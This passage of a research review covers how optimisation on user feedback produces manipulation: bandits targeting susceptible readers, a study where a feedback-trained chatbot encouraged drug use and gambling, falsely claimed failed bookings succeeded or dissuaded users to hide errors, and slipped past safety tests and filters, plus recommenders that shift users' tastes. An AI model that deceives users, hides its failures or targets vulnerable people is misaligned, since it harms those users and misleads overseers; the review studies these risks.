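| Ying and colleagues | GPT-4o as a client | The agent's instructions | GPT-4o compared statements with the private profile |
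| Jiang and colleagues | Facebook users | The model's parameters, through predicted clicks | None reported |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT users | The model's parameters, alongside other signals | No test for sycophancy |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | British survey participants | The model's parameters, or the choice of reply | A model with web access rated each claim |

None of these five projects trained a model on real purchases and then counted its false claims. That experiment would settle how well the simulated results apply to conversion testing. The two commercial systems learned from real users, but neither company published a measure of honesty before and after training. The simulations measured honesty, but their customers were models. Hackenburg and colleagues tested real people and measured accuracy, but they studied political opinions.

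Simulated customers could make the danger look larger or smaller than it is. El and Zou point out that real people can draw on outside knowledge and penalise made-up claims, while GPT-4o mini was given only the two pitches. A simulated audience may also favour text that resembles its own writing. But the simulated customers processed both pitches in full and under no time pressure. A tired person on a phone may be easier to rush with a countdown or confuse with a badly worded checkbox, and none of the simulations tested those tactics.

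Simulated votes also have less random variation than real customers' responses. A simulated customer always makes a choice, so 20 votes are enough to pick a winner. Meta used only texts with at least 2,000 views each, and its reward model still predicted the better of two texts just 57% of the time. Simulated votes are cheap as well, which gives companies a reason to train on them first and show real customers only the finished product. El and Zou's experiments took about 75 hours in total on a single graphics processor, not counting the calls to OpenAI's models. When they tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini itself, OpenAI's service rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

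The gap between simulated and real customers would also narrow if people let AI assistants shop for them. El and Zou note that a seller's model would then be writing for another model, much as it did in their experiment. False claims would be less profitable if the assistant could look up facts such as the material of a watch case, but an assistant that relied on the seller's description would be unable to check them, like GPT-4o mini in the experiment.

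## Personalisation and the targeting of susceptible people

An A/B test picks one winner for everybody, so a manipulative variant has to raise the average conversion rate to be kept. Many companies now choose a variant for each user instead. A message that puts off most people can then stay in use if the system finds the few people it works on and shows it only to them.

### How a contextual bandit chooses

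The usual tool for this is the contextual bandit, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler with several machines has to divide the coins between the one that has paid best so far and those still largely untried. A contextual bandit makes the same trade-off when choosing which variant to show, using what it has recorded about each visitor. In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) developed a version called LinUCB and tested it on data from Yahoo's front page.

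If the newspaper used LinUCB to choose between two messages, the algorithm would go through four steps for each visitor:

1. It describes the visitor with a list of numbers, *x*, such as age and number of earlier visits.
2. It gives each variant *a* a score: *x*ᵀθ̂ₐ + α√(*x*ᵀAₐ⁻¹*x*).
3. It shows the variant with the highest score and records the result *r*, which is 1 if the visitor subscribes and 0 if not.
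4. It updates its records for that variant only, because nobody knows how the visitor would have responded to the other one.

The first part of the score, *x*ᵀθ̂ₐ, is the predicted conversion rate. The algorithm calculates it by multiplying each number in *x* by its weight in θ̂ₐ and adding up the results. The second part is a bonus for uncertainty, scaled by the constant α. The matrix Aₐ records what kinds of visitors have seen the variant so far. The bonus uses its inverse, Aₐ⁻¹, so it is largest for kinds of visitors who have rarely seen the variant.

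The record Aₐ starts with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and a second record, bₐ, starts as all zeros. To update them, the algorithm adds *xx*ᵀ, the table of products of every pair of numbers in *x*, to Aₐ and adds *rx* to bₐ. The new weights are θ̂ₐ = Aₐ⁻¹bₐ.

The formula becomes much simpler if *x* records only which of several groups a visitor belongs to. When *n* people from a group have seen a variant and *c* of them have subscribed, its score for that group is

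*c*/(*n* + 1) + α/√(*n* + 1).

LinUCB earned 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored the context, on logs of more than 33 million events at Yahoo. Much of this personalisation is harmless. In an example from Li and colleagues, a teenage boy is more likely to want an article about iPods than one about retirement plans. But the score depends only on who responded to what, so LinUCB would exploit a visitor's anxiety about missing out in the same way as an interest in iPods.

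### A message that works on one visitor in fifty

Suppose the newspaper's ordinary page converts 4% of all visitors, and a susceptible group makes up 2% of visitors. The agent writes a new message that converts 40% of that group but only 3% of everyone else. The table shows the expected number of subscriptions from 10,000 visitors.

| Who sees the new message | From 200 susceptible visitors | From 9,800 others | Total | Conversion rate |
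|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8 | 392 | 400 | 4.00% |
| Everybody | 80 | 294 | 374 | 3.74% |
| Only the susceptible | 80 | 392 | 472 | 4.72% |

An ordinary A/B test would reject this message because it loses to the existing page when everybody sees it. With targeting, it raises the conversion rate by 18%, and all 72 extra subscriptions come from the 200 susceptible people. The numbers would be the same if the message offered a student discount, which most visitors can't use. But if it is a false warning that frightens anxious people, the bandit has kept a manipulative variant that the A/B test would have rejected. Complaints from so few people might also barely change a company-wide guardrail metric, although a check by subgroup could reveal them.

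The bandit would also learn that the message raises conversions among susceptible people before it learned that the message lowers them among everyone else. About 25 susceptible people per version would usually be enough to tell a 40% conversion rate from a 4% one, and 2,500 visitors would include that many. Telling 3% from 4% among the others takes about 5,300 people per version.

Real data don't record who is susceptible, but the newspaper doesn't need to identify these people accurately. The message raises the conversion rate in any group where more than 2.7% of people are susceptible, which is only slightly above the 2% in the whole population. Suppose the bandit shows the message to 10% of visitors, and this group includes only half of the susceptible people. The overall conversion rate still rises to 4.27%, even though nine in ten of those who see the message are not susceptible.

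Some real offers also get very different responses from different people, though a gap of 40% to 3% is extreme. In the European newspaper experiment described earlier, auto-renewal deterred many readers but earned money from those slow to cancel. A bandit rewarded for revenue could learn which readers tend to forget to cancel, and show auto-renewal mainly to them.

### Notifications chosen for each user

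Aampe, a company that sells marketing software, uses a bandit algorithm to send phone notifications. *Agentic Personalisation of Cross-Channel Marketing Experiences* (Abboud, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) describes how Aampe's agents choose the timing, frequency and content of messages for each user. Marketers write the pieces of text, such as greetings and descriptions of an offer, and the agent decides which combination to send.

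The agent uses a method called Thompson sampling. For each possible choice *a*, such as a tone of voice, it keeps a probability distribution for the effect Δ*Y* that the choice would have on a user in situation *x*. It draws one random value from each distribution,

Δ*Y*ₐ ~ P(Δ*Y* | *a*, *x*),

and picks the choice with the highest draw. A choice that the agent has rarely tried has a wide distribution, so it sometimes draws a high value and gets another chance. With more evidence the distribution narrows, and the agent settles on what works.

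The agent estimates Δ*Y* by measuring how a user's activity changed after a message and subtracting the change over the same period among similar users who got no message. Activity is a weighted count of actions in the app, with more weight given to actions that tend to accompany a goal such as a purchase and to actions closer in time to the message.

Abboud and colleagues tested the system for three weeks on 6.4 million users of an app for services such as taxis and food delivery. The share of users who made a purchase or completed another goal rose by about 0.1 to 0.45 percentage points for each of the four features tested. The system sent personalised notifications in addition to the app's usual ones, so some of the gain may have come from sending more messages. The app has since extended the system to all its users, and Aampe says its deployment reaches 150 million people.

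*Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler, 2026) reports a longer trial on 8.8 million people who had stopped using a delivery app. For the first four months, marketers kept adding and refining the text the agents used, and people opened the app from a notification on 65% more days than the control group. The agents then ran for seven months without anyone adding or refining text, and the difference was still 57%. The agents had little effect on purchases. People bought something on 0.3% more days than the control group in the first phase and 0.2% more in the second, when the margin of error included zero.

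Neither paper reports results by type of user, so outsiders can't tell whether the gains came from a small group. As with Ascend, the agents could send a false claim only if a person had written it. Jeunen and colleagues expect language models to take over the writing. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (Agrawal, 2026), a survey of such systems, reports that some companies have already moved in that direction. One online shop's system chose between urgency, value, social proof and novelty for each user, based on their segment and past responses. It reportedly raised conversions by 8.3%, with the gains concentrated among people who had ignored generic messages. Records of who responds to urgency could also be used to choose who sees a false stock warning.

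### A chatbot that learned to single people out

A bandit chooses among existing messages, while a language model trained on users' reactions can learn to write differently for different people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration of this. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, as a chatbot in four settings.

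| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for a harmful habit, such as drug use, gambling or theft | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool always fails and the user can't see the error | Claim that the booking succeeded, or discourage the user from booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks so that the user is more likely to try it |
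| Politics | Asks a politically charged question | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations, and other language models simulated the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues labelled the top sixteenth of conversations "thumbs up" and the bottom sixteenth "thumbs down". They then trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes a model more likely to write replies like the liked ones and less likely to write replies like the disliked ones. The updated chatbot held new conversations, and the cycle continued until the ratings stopped rising.

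When all the simulated users rewarded harmful replies, the chatbot began producing them within a few rounds. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medication from work. The chatbot called the plan clever and advised her on keeping the inventory straight so that nobody would notice.

Most people in therapy would not reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population and gave the chatbot a short profile of each user. Some profiles described people who relied too heavily on the chatbot and were easily convinced, and only these users gave high ratings when it encouraged their harmful habits. The others were independent and preferred good advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage these habits in them while advising everyone else appropriately.

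Harm to the susceptible users hardly depended on how rare they were. The forum post *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* suggests that the number of examples matters, not their share of the data. If so, large companies are the most exposed, since 2% of ten million users is 200,000 people.

Profiles that describe someone as easily convinced make targeting look easier than it may be in practice. Further tests removed this clue and made half the users susceptible. In one, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to exploit people who liked red. Another test had no profiles and identical opening messages, so the chatbot had to work out from the conversation who was susceptible. It made many mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

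This is closer to chosen manipulation than to selected manipulation. When the researchers asked a trained chatbot whether recommending drugs was ever excusable, it said no. Yet it recommended them to susceptible users, and in the reasoning it wrote beforehand, it nearly always argued that this was for the user's own good. In its reasoning about one man with a methamphetamine addiction, it also wrote that validating his beliefs would "keep him coming back to therapy". Williams and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

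### Safety tests and filters

Williams and colleagues gave the harmful chatbots two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Even chatbots trained entirely on susceptible users often scored about the same as the original model. In the therapy setting, chatbots trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original. A likely reason is that the test questions contained none of the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

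The researchers then tried to prevent the behaviour by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, but this had little effect, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. In the therapy setting, the safety examples improved the chatbot's test scores without making it much less harmful, so a company relying on the tests would have been falsely reassured.

Using GPT-4o mini to filter out harmful conversations before training worked better. The versions tested included one with a written set of principles, one that scored harm from 1 to 5, and one that used the removed conversations as examples of what to avoid. These often reduced harm, but none was best in every setting.

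In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to falsely claim that bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the trip. Users would soon discover a false confirmation, but they might never realise that the chatbot had discouraged them because its tool was broken. The filter missed this even though its input included the failed booking and its instructions listed hiding errors as a form of deception.

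In the therapy setting, the filter recognised most of the harmful replies, but the chatbot learned to write them anyway. The forum post's explanation is that, among the conversations that passed the filter, slightly harmful replies still got higher ratings than harmless ones, and the chatbot extended the pattern to much worse replies that it had never trained on. Eventually the filter rejected nearly all of the chatbot's therapy conversations. An experiment loop could have the same problem if it removed false stock warnings but still rewarded every other kind of pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises a similar concern that training models to be truthful can accidentally reward deception that is harder to detect.

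### Newer models and real users

Williams and colleagues set out to show that targeting can emerge, but don't estimate how often it would. They acknowledge that their simulated ratings don't represent users in general, that real booking tools don't fail every time, and that risky choices in the advice setting turn out unrealistically well. They couldn't determine whether longer conversations make the problem worse, because training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable. They argue that the result still matters if even a small minority of real users reward harmful replies.

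Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the Llama model. All of these models are now old and small, and no one appears to have published a direct replication on newer ones. Recently, researchers have mostly studied other questions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with people in the US, the UK and India, but it measures how models manipulate people, not what they learn from users' ratings. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) is about detecting assistants that target vulnerable customers, such as people who disclose distress.

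There is little evidence of learned targeting in real products. Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user reactions, including Chai. They think such training could explain the behaviour, but they could not test this because they had no access to the companies' systems. In its account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI doesn't say whether the model flattered some people more than others.

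### How much personalisation adds

Several experiments suggest that these worries are exaggerated, because tailoring a message to its reader often makes little difference. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write short messages about four political issues. Some participants read a message tailored to personal details they had supplied, such as their age and political affiliation. Others read a message tailored to the wrong details, or the best message GPT-4 could write for a general audience.

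| Message | Average change in support |
|---|---|
| Tailored to the reader | 4.83 percentage points |
| Tailored to the wrong details | 3.12 percentage points |
| General | 6.20 percentage points |

The general message did best, although its lead over the correctly tailored one could be due to chance. Giving GPT-4 more details about the reader did not clearly help. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* also found no evidence that tailored messages were more persuasive than a single generic one.

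Matz and colleagues (2024) used earlier versions of ChatGPT to match advertisements and political appeals to people's personalities and moral values, and found that this generally made them more persuasive. Of the 33 effects they tested, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. People who saw a personalised advertisement for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who saw a generic one. The difference for trainers could have been due to chance. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* also reports small gains, equivalent to persuading about 2,500 more people in every 100,000 when an advertisement fits their personality than when it has a typical mismatch. Telling people about the targeting may not protect them. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella,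 Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that the advantage remained despite a pop-up warning.

Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments compared different things. Most of the positive results show that a message works better on people it fits than on people it doesn't, but a company deciding whether to personalise needs to know whether a tailored message beats its best general one. Matz and colleagues compared tailored messages with generic ones only in their last study, which covered the trip and the trainers, and the generic advertisements came from a one-line prompt. Their participants also rated advertisements and named prices without spending any money. The evidence that tailored messages beat a company's best general one by a large average margin is therefore weak. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts agree that their own result is not conclusive and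 expect other experiments to find an advantage.

A small average gain can still come with serious harm to a few people. In the newspaper example, targeting raised the overall conversion rate by only 0.72 percentage points, which a study would need about 12,600 people in each group to detect reliably, yet the susceptible visitors subscribed ten times as often. Hackenburg and Margetts found that tailored messages worked better on people aged 46 or over than on younger people, but age was one of six characteristics they checked, so this could be a coincidence.

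These experiments also gave the model a description of each person and only one attempt at persuasion, so it could not learn from people's responses, as a bandit or a trained chatbot does to find the people it can influence. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), chatbots tried to manipulate people, and the median change in belief was only 3.3 points. The standard deviation was about 22, so some people changed their minds far more than others. Language models could predict these changes only moderately well, and personal information about the user did not consistently improve the predictions. A company that messages the same people every week can see what each of them responded to last time, which is a better guide to influencing them than their age or personality.

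## Recommender systems that change their users

A contextual bandit can find the people on whom a message already works. A recommender that serves the same people every day can also get more clicks by changing what they will click on, since what it shows them today can affect their choices next month. Whether its objective rewards this depends on how far into the future the objective counts clicks.

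### Serving a taste or creating one

Let *r*ₜ stand for a user's engagement on visit *t*, for example 1 for a click and 0 for no click. A one-step recommender shows whatever has the highest expected *r*ₜ on the current visit. A recommender built for long-term engagement, usually with reinforcement learning, maximises the expected value of a sum over many visits:

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later visits. When γ is 0, the two objectives are the same.

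Suppose the newspaper's app shows a reader one article per visit. At first, she clicks on news reports 50% of the time and on angry opinion columns 30% of the time. Reports don't change her taste, but once the app has shown her a column, she will click on the next column 80% of the time.

| What the app shows | Expected clicks, visit 1 | Expected clicks, visit 2 | Total with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
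| A report, then a report | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| A column, then a column | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.02 |

A one-step recommender shows her the report both times. The column scores higher on the long-term objective, because showing it loses 0.2 clicks on the first visit but gains 0.3 on the second. Shifting her taste yields more discounted clicks whenever 0.3 + 0.8γ is greater than 0.5 + 0.5γ, that is, when γ is above two-thirds.

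Most readers visit more than twice. If the new taste lasts, giving up *c* clicks today to gain *g* clicks on every later visit pays when

*g*γ / (1 − γ) > *c*.

With γ = 0.99, the left side is 99*g*. The app would give up 0.2 clicks today for a gain of just over 0.002 on each later visit, so it can benefit from changing the reader's taste even by an amount the reader would never notice.

The calculation would be the same if she came to love long science reports and was glad of it. A one-step recommender can also change tastes by accident. If she initially clicked on columns 51% of the time, it would show her columns and her taste for them would grow. But it would never accept a lower chance of a click now in order to change her taste, as the long-term recommender does. She cannot know that the app picked today's column for its effect on her taste, so the influence is covert in the sense that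 matters for manipulation.

### How testing can bring out a hidden incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) found that keeping to a one-step objective can fail to avoid the problem. Auto-induced distributional shift is any change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. A recommender can cause it by changing what its users like, or by changing who its users are, for example by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict. Such shifts are not always bad. An effective collision warning, for instance, changes its own data by preventing crashes. The paper calls an incentive "hidden" if the learner would not learn to act on it no matter how long it trained.

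In their simplest reinforcement learning experiment, a learner plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating on the current turn, but cooperating adds a full point to the next turn. A learner rewarded only for the current turn should defect, and a basic one did. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of the learner at once and repeatedly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often cooperated, although each still learned only from the current turn. Learners that happened to cooperate tended to score better, so the replacement step copied them more often.

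An experiment loop adds the same kind of selection. Suppose the newspaper tests two one-step recommenders for a month, each on its own group of readers, and keeps the one that gets more clicks. If one of them happens to give its readers a taste for angry columns, they click more during the rest of the month and it wins. This happens even though each recommender optimizes only for the current visit, because the test counts clicks over the whole month.

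Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners among several copies of the environment so that one learner's sacrifice benefits the next learner to arrive. The newspaper could do something similar by moving readers between the two recommenders every day. The remedy brought cooperation in the game down to nearly its normal level, but it did not work well in a simulated news recommender. Daily swaps would also stop the newspaper from measuring lasting effects, which is often the purpose of a long test.

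The news simulation was built on the assumptions that seeing an article raises a user's interest in its topic, and that how much people use the service depends on how much they like the top article. Users' interests were therefore certain to shift, and the experiment tested whether selection through population-based training would increase the shift. With this training, the recommenders predicted clicks better, but they also changed the users faster and moved their interests further. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Less accurate ones caused less shift with selection than without it, so a company might see no sign of the problem until its recommender improved.

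### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) define the problem formally in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. In their version of the earlier causal diagram, the path to the reward runs through the user's interests, which the system cannot observe. User tampering is "learnable" if the system can affect those interests and would earn more reward by doing so. A system "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on people's later preferences. Without that effect, the newspaper's app would have shown the report on both visits, so by this definition its choice of the column is user tampering.

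To see whether an algorithm would learn to do this, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a feed that recommends 30 articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five kinds of user ranged from strong left to strong right. A strong-left user, for example, started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. Based on studies of real social media users, the simulation also assumed that showing people articles from the opposing side makes them more likely to click on their own side's articles.

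The recommender was trained with Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. It showed them mainly right-wing articles in the second quarter, although few users clicked on them, and left-wing articles in the second half, when users had become keener on those. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrist users could not be polarised in this simulation, and the recommender gave them what they already preferred.

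The arithmetic is similar to that in the newspaper example. Showing seven right-wing articles to a strong-left user loses about two clicks. If those articles raised the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles to the simulation's maximum of 75%, the 15 articles in the second half would get about five extra clicks.

A much cruder recommender, which made random choices for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most popular source, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the algorithm repeatedly learned the polarising strategy even though it gained little reward by doing so. A company might therefore lose little by avoiding the strategy, though the comparison is imperfect because random recommendations polarise some users too. The simulation shows that a standard algorithm can find and use such an effect when one exists, but not how strong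 the effect is in real people or whether an algorithm could find it among millions of users and videos.

### Penalising changes in preference

If a company could predict how a new recommender would change people, it could reject the recommender before anyone used it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose training a model on records of what past users saw and chose, then using it to simulate how users' preferences would develop under the new recommender.

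Deciding which changes are bad is harder. Rather than define them, the researchers pick two sets of preferences that they consider fairly safe: the ones people started with and the ones they would have developed if the recommender had shown them random items. They ask how much people would have valued the recommended items under each set. A recommender is suspect if its recommendations do well only under the preferences it produced.

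They tested the idea on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. The table gives the total value of ten recommendations by each standard. They trained the penalised recommenders to score well on all three.

| Recommender | By preferences at the time | By starting preferences | By preferences under random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
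| One-step, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

In this simulation, the long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the one-step recommender, but its recommendations were worth nothing by the standards its users had started with. The penalty corrected this, but it also cut the long-term recommender's engagement by 30%, to below that of the one-step recommender, although Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight.

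When the researchers replaced the users' true preferences with the model's predictions, the penalty still worked nearly as well. The predictions made the unpenalised recommender look less harmful than it was, but still correctly showed it to be worse than the penalised one.

Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which long-term training would lead to manipulation. The simulated users were more predictable when they held certain preferences, so a recommender could gain by steering them toward those preferences. Both reference points are also debatable, because a penalty based on starting preferences discourages people from developing new interests, and few people would call a random feed natural. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will sometimes penalise harmless recommenders.

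Companies do train recommenders for the long term, and both papers cite such work at Facebook. The YouTube agents described earlier also write rewards intended to capture long-term satisfaction. But according to Carroll and colleagues, as of 2022 nobody had measured how much recommenders undesirably influence users' preferences in practice.

### What engagement ranking shows people

Studies of real platforms have mostly examined the simpler question of whether feeds ranked by engagement show people what they say they want. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for each person and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random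 order, without being told which list each came from.

The tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose expressed more anger than the newest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17. Readers wanted to see the chosen tweets only slightly more than the newest ones, by 0.06, and for political tweets they preferred the newest ones, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm chose their tweets.

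The algorithm's tweets left readers slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious, and anger rose the most. The researchers had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, because platforms use A/B tests to find rankings that keep people coming back, and people presumably come back to what makes them feel good.

Milli and colleagues then built a third list from the tweets each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents hardly changed. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore make feeds calmer and more one-sided.

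These findings describe a single moment, so they show that the algorithm's choices differ from what people say they want, but not that it changed what anyone wants. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### Experiments that changed people's feeds

Researchers who want to know whether feeds change people have to alter the feeds and wait for any effects. In the largest such project, Meta let academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election and had no right to block publication of the results.

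Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to one that showed the newest posts first. People spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. The switch had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes over three months.

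A companion experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), tested the popular theory that social media makes people more extreme by surrounding them with those who agree with them. The study included 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, it lowered the ranking of all content from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. Such content made up 36% of what the treatment group saw, compared with 54% in the control group. The change had no measurable effect on any of eight outcomes, including hostility towards the other party, extremity of views and belief in false claims. The experiment was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each outcome.

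These results are strong evidence against the idea that the algorithm was quickly making Facebook's users more extreme. One possible explanation is that politics made up only about 7% of the typical American user's feed.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment conducted in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) whose feeds contained at least some politics. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model to find posts expressing attitudes such as hatred of the other party or support for political violence. For a week, the extension pushed these posts down the feed for some people and added more of them for others.

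Participants who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. Both intervals come close to zero. The two effects were also about the same size, even though the first group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group and the second saw only 23% more. Anger and sadness also changed while people used the feed, but there was no clear difference in emotions after the experiment.

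The experiment found no significant change in time spent on X, reposts or likes, although the results leaned towards more engagement when the feed was more hostile. Among political posts, hostile ones did not attract more engagement than moderate ones. User tampering requires both that the feed can change people and that the change increases engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found evidence for the first but not the second, at least within a week.

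### Turning an algorithm on

Participants in all the Meta experiments had already used the algorithm for years, so turning it off would not reveal an effect that had occurred earlier and persisted. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility by turning the algorithm on for some users and off for others. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one. About a quarter had previously used the chronological feed, and some of them switched to the algorithmic feed for the experiment.

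| Outcome, in standard deviations | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (could be chance) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 (could be chance) |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Following conservative accounts | +0.17 | +0.01 (could be chance) |

Turning the algorithm on moved people's views on issues such as the war in Ukraine and the investigations of Donald Trump in a conservative direction, but turning it off did not move them back. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm showed people conservative activists, and some people followed those accounts, which stayed in their feeds afterwards. To check this, they looked at what the chronological feed would have shown each group at the end. It contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts for people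 who had spent the seven weeks with the algorithm on than for people who had kept it off.

Of the field experiments here, this one comes closest to what happens in the simulations. The algorithm raised engagement and changed the choices that determine what people see later. But there is no evidence that X's system promoted conservative posts because of their effect on users' later behaviour. It may have promoted them for their immediate engagement or because of company decisions, and a one-step recommender could have had the same effect.

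The result for turning the algorithm on also comes from only about 1,200 people, who had chosen the chronological feed and may react differently from most users. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they can't rule out differences in personality. They also warn that the direction of the effect may be specific to X in 2023.

### Separating the viewer from the algorithm on YouTube

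People who watch a lot of extreme videos on YouTube may have been led to them by its recommendations or may have gone looking for them. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, separated the two explanations with automated accounts, or bots, that copied real people's viewing. They took the viewing histories of 125 users, most of whom watched some far-right content. For each user, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the user had actually watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations, with one choosing the top suggestion in the sidebar, one a random suggestion from the sidebar and one a random suggestion from the homepage.

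On average, the bots that followed the recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real person had watched. The difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, and far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially for bots with a long far-right history.

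An earlier kind of audit had less reassuring results. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* found that partisan users mostly got suggestions that matched their politics, and that the suggestions became slightly more extreme as users followed them. Channels in categories such as conspiracy or alt-right made up at most 2.5% of recommendations, but more than 32% of users came across them. The results of the two kinds of audit are compatible, because recommendations can lean towards a viewer's politics and still be milder than what the viewer would have picked.

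Hosseinmardi and colleagues use the bots to calculate a user's preference by subtracting the partisanship of the recommended videos from that of the videos the person watched. This separates the viewer's influence from the algorithm's during those 60 videos. But if years of recommendations had given someone a taste for far-right videos, the calculation would count that taste as the viewer's own, which is a serious limitation when studying whether recommenders change their users. The data also come from 2021 and 2022, after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, so they provide little evidence about the older system that first caused the alarm.

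Bots have no political attitudes, so measuring attitude change requires human participants. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 participants on a site built to look like YouTube. In three of them, people chose up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, some were offered a balanced set of four suggestions, while others got three that agreed with the video and one that didn't. The fourth experiment assigned people to sequences of videos that either stayed the same or grew more extreme. The slanted suggestions changed what people watched and for how long, but neither kind of experiment found a substantial effect on political attitudes.

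### What a study of a few months can rule out

These null results are evidence that changing a feed does not have large, fast effects on the average user's politics. The results are hard to reconcile with the claim that recommenders radicalise large numbers of people within weeks. Several research groups obtained them using different methods on different platforms, and some of the experiments were big enough to detect fairly small changes.

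The Facebook experiment could not rule out an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. If attitudes follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move about 2% of people across the midpoint. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the US at the time, so 2% would be more than four million people.

Slow effects are also hard to exclude. If a feed moved people by 0.01 standard deviations a month, the shift after three months would be 0.03, too small to detect, but after five years it would be 0.6. Nobody has shown that effects build up like this, and they could just as well fade as people get used to a feed or leave it. Piccardi and colleagues measured changes in emotion that were short-lived, which suggests that some effects do fade.

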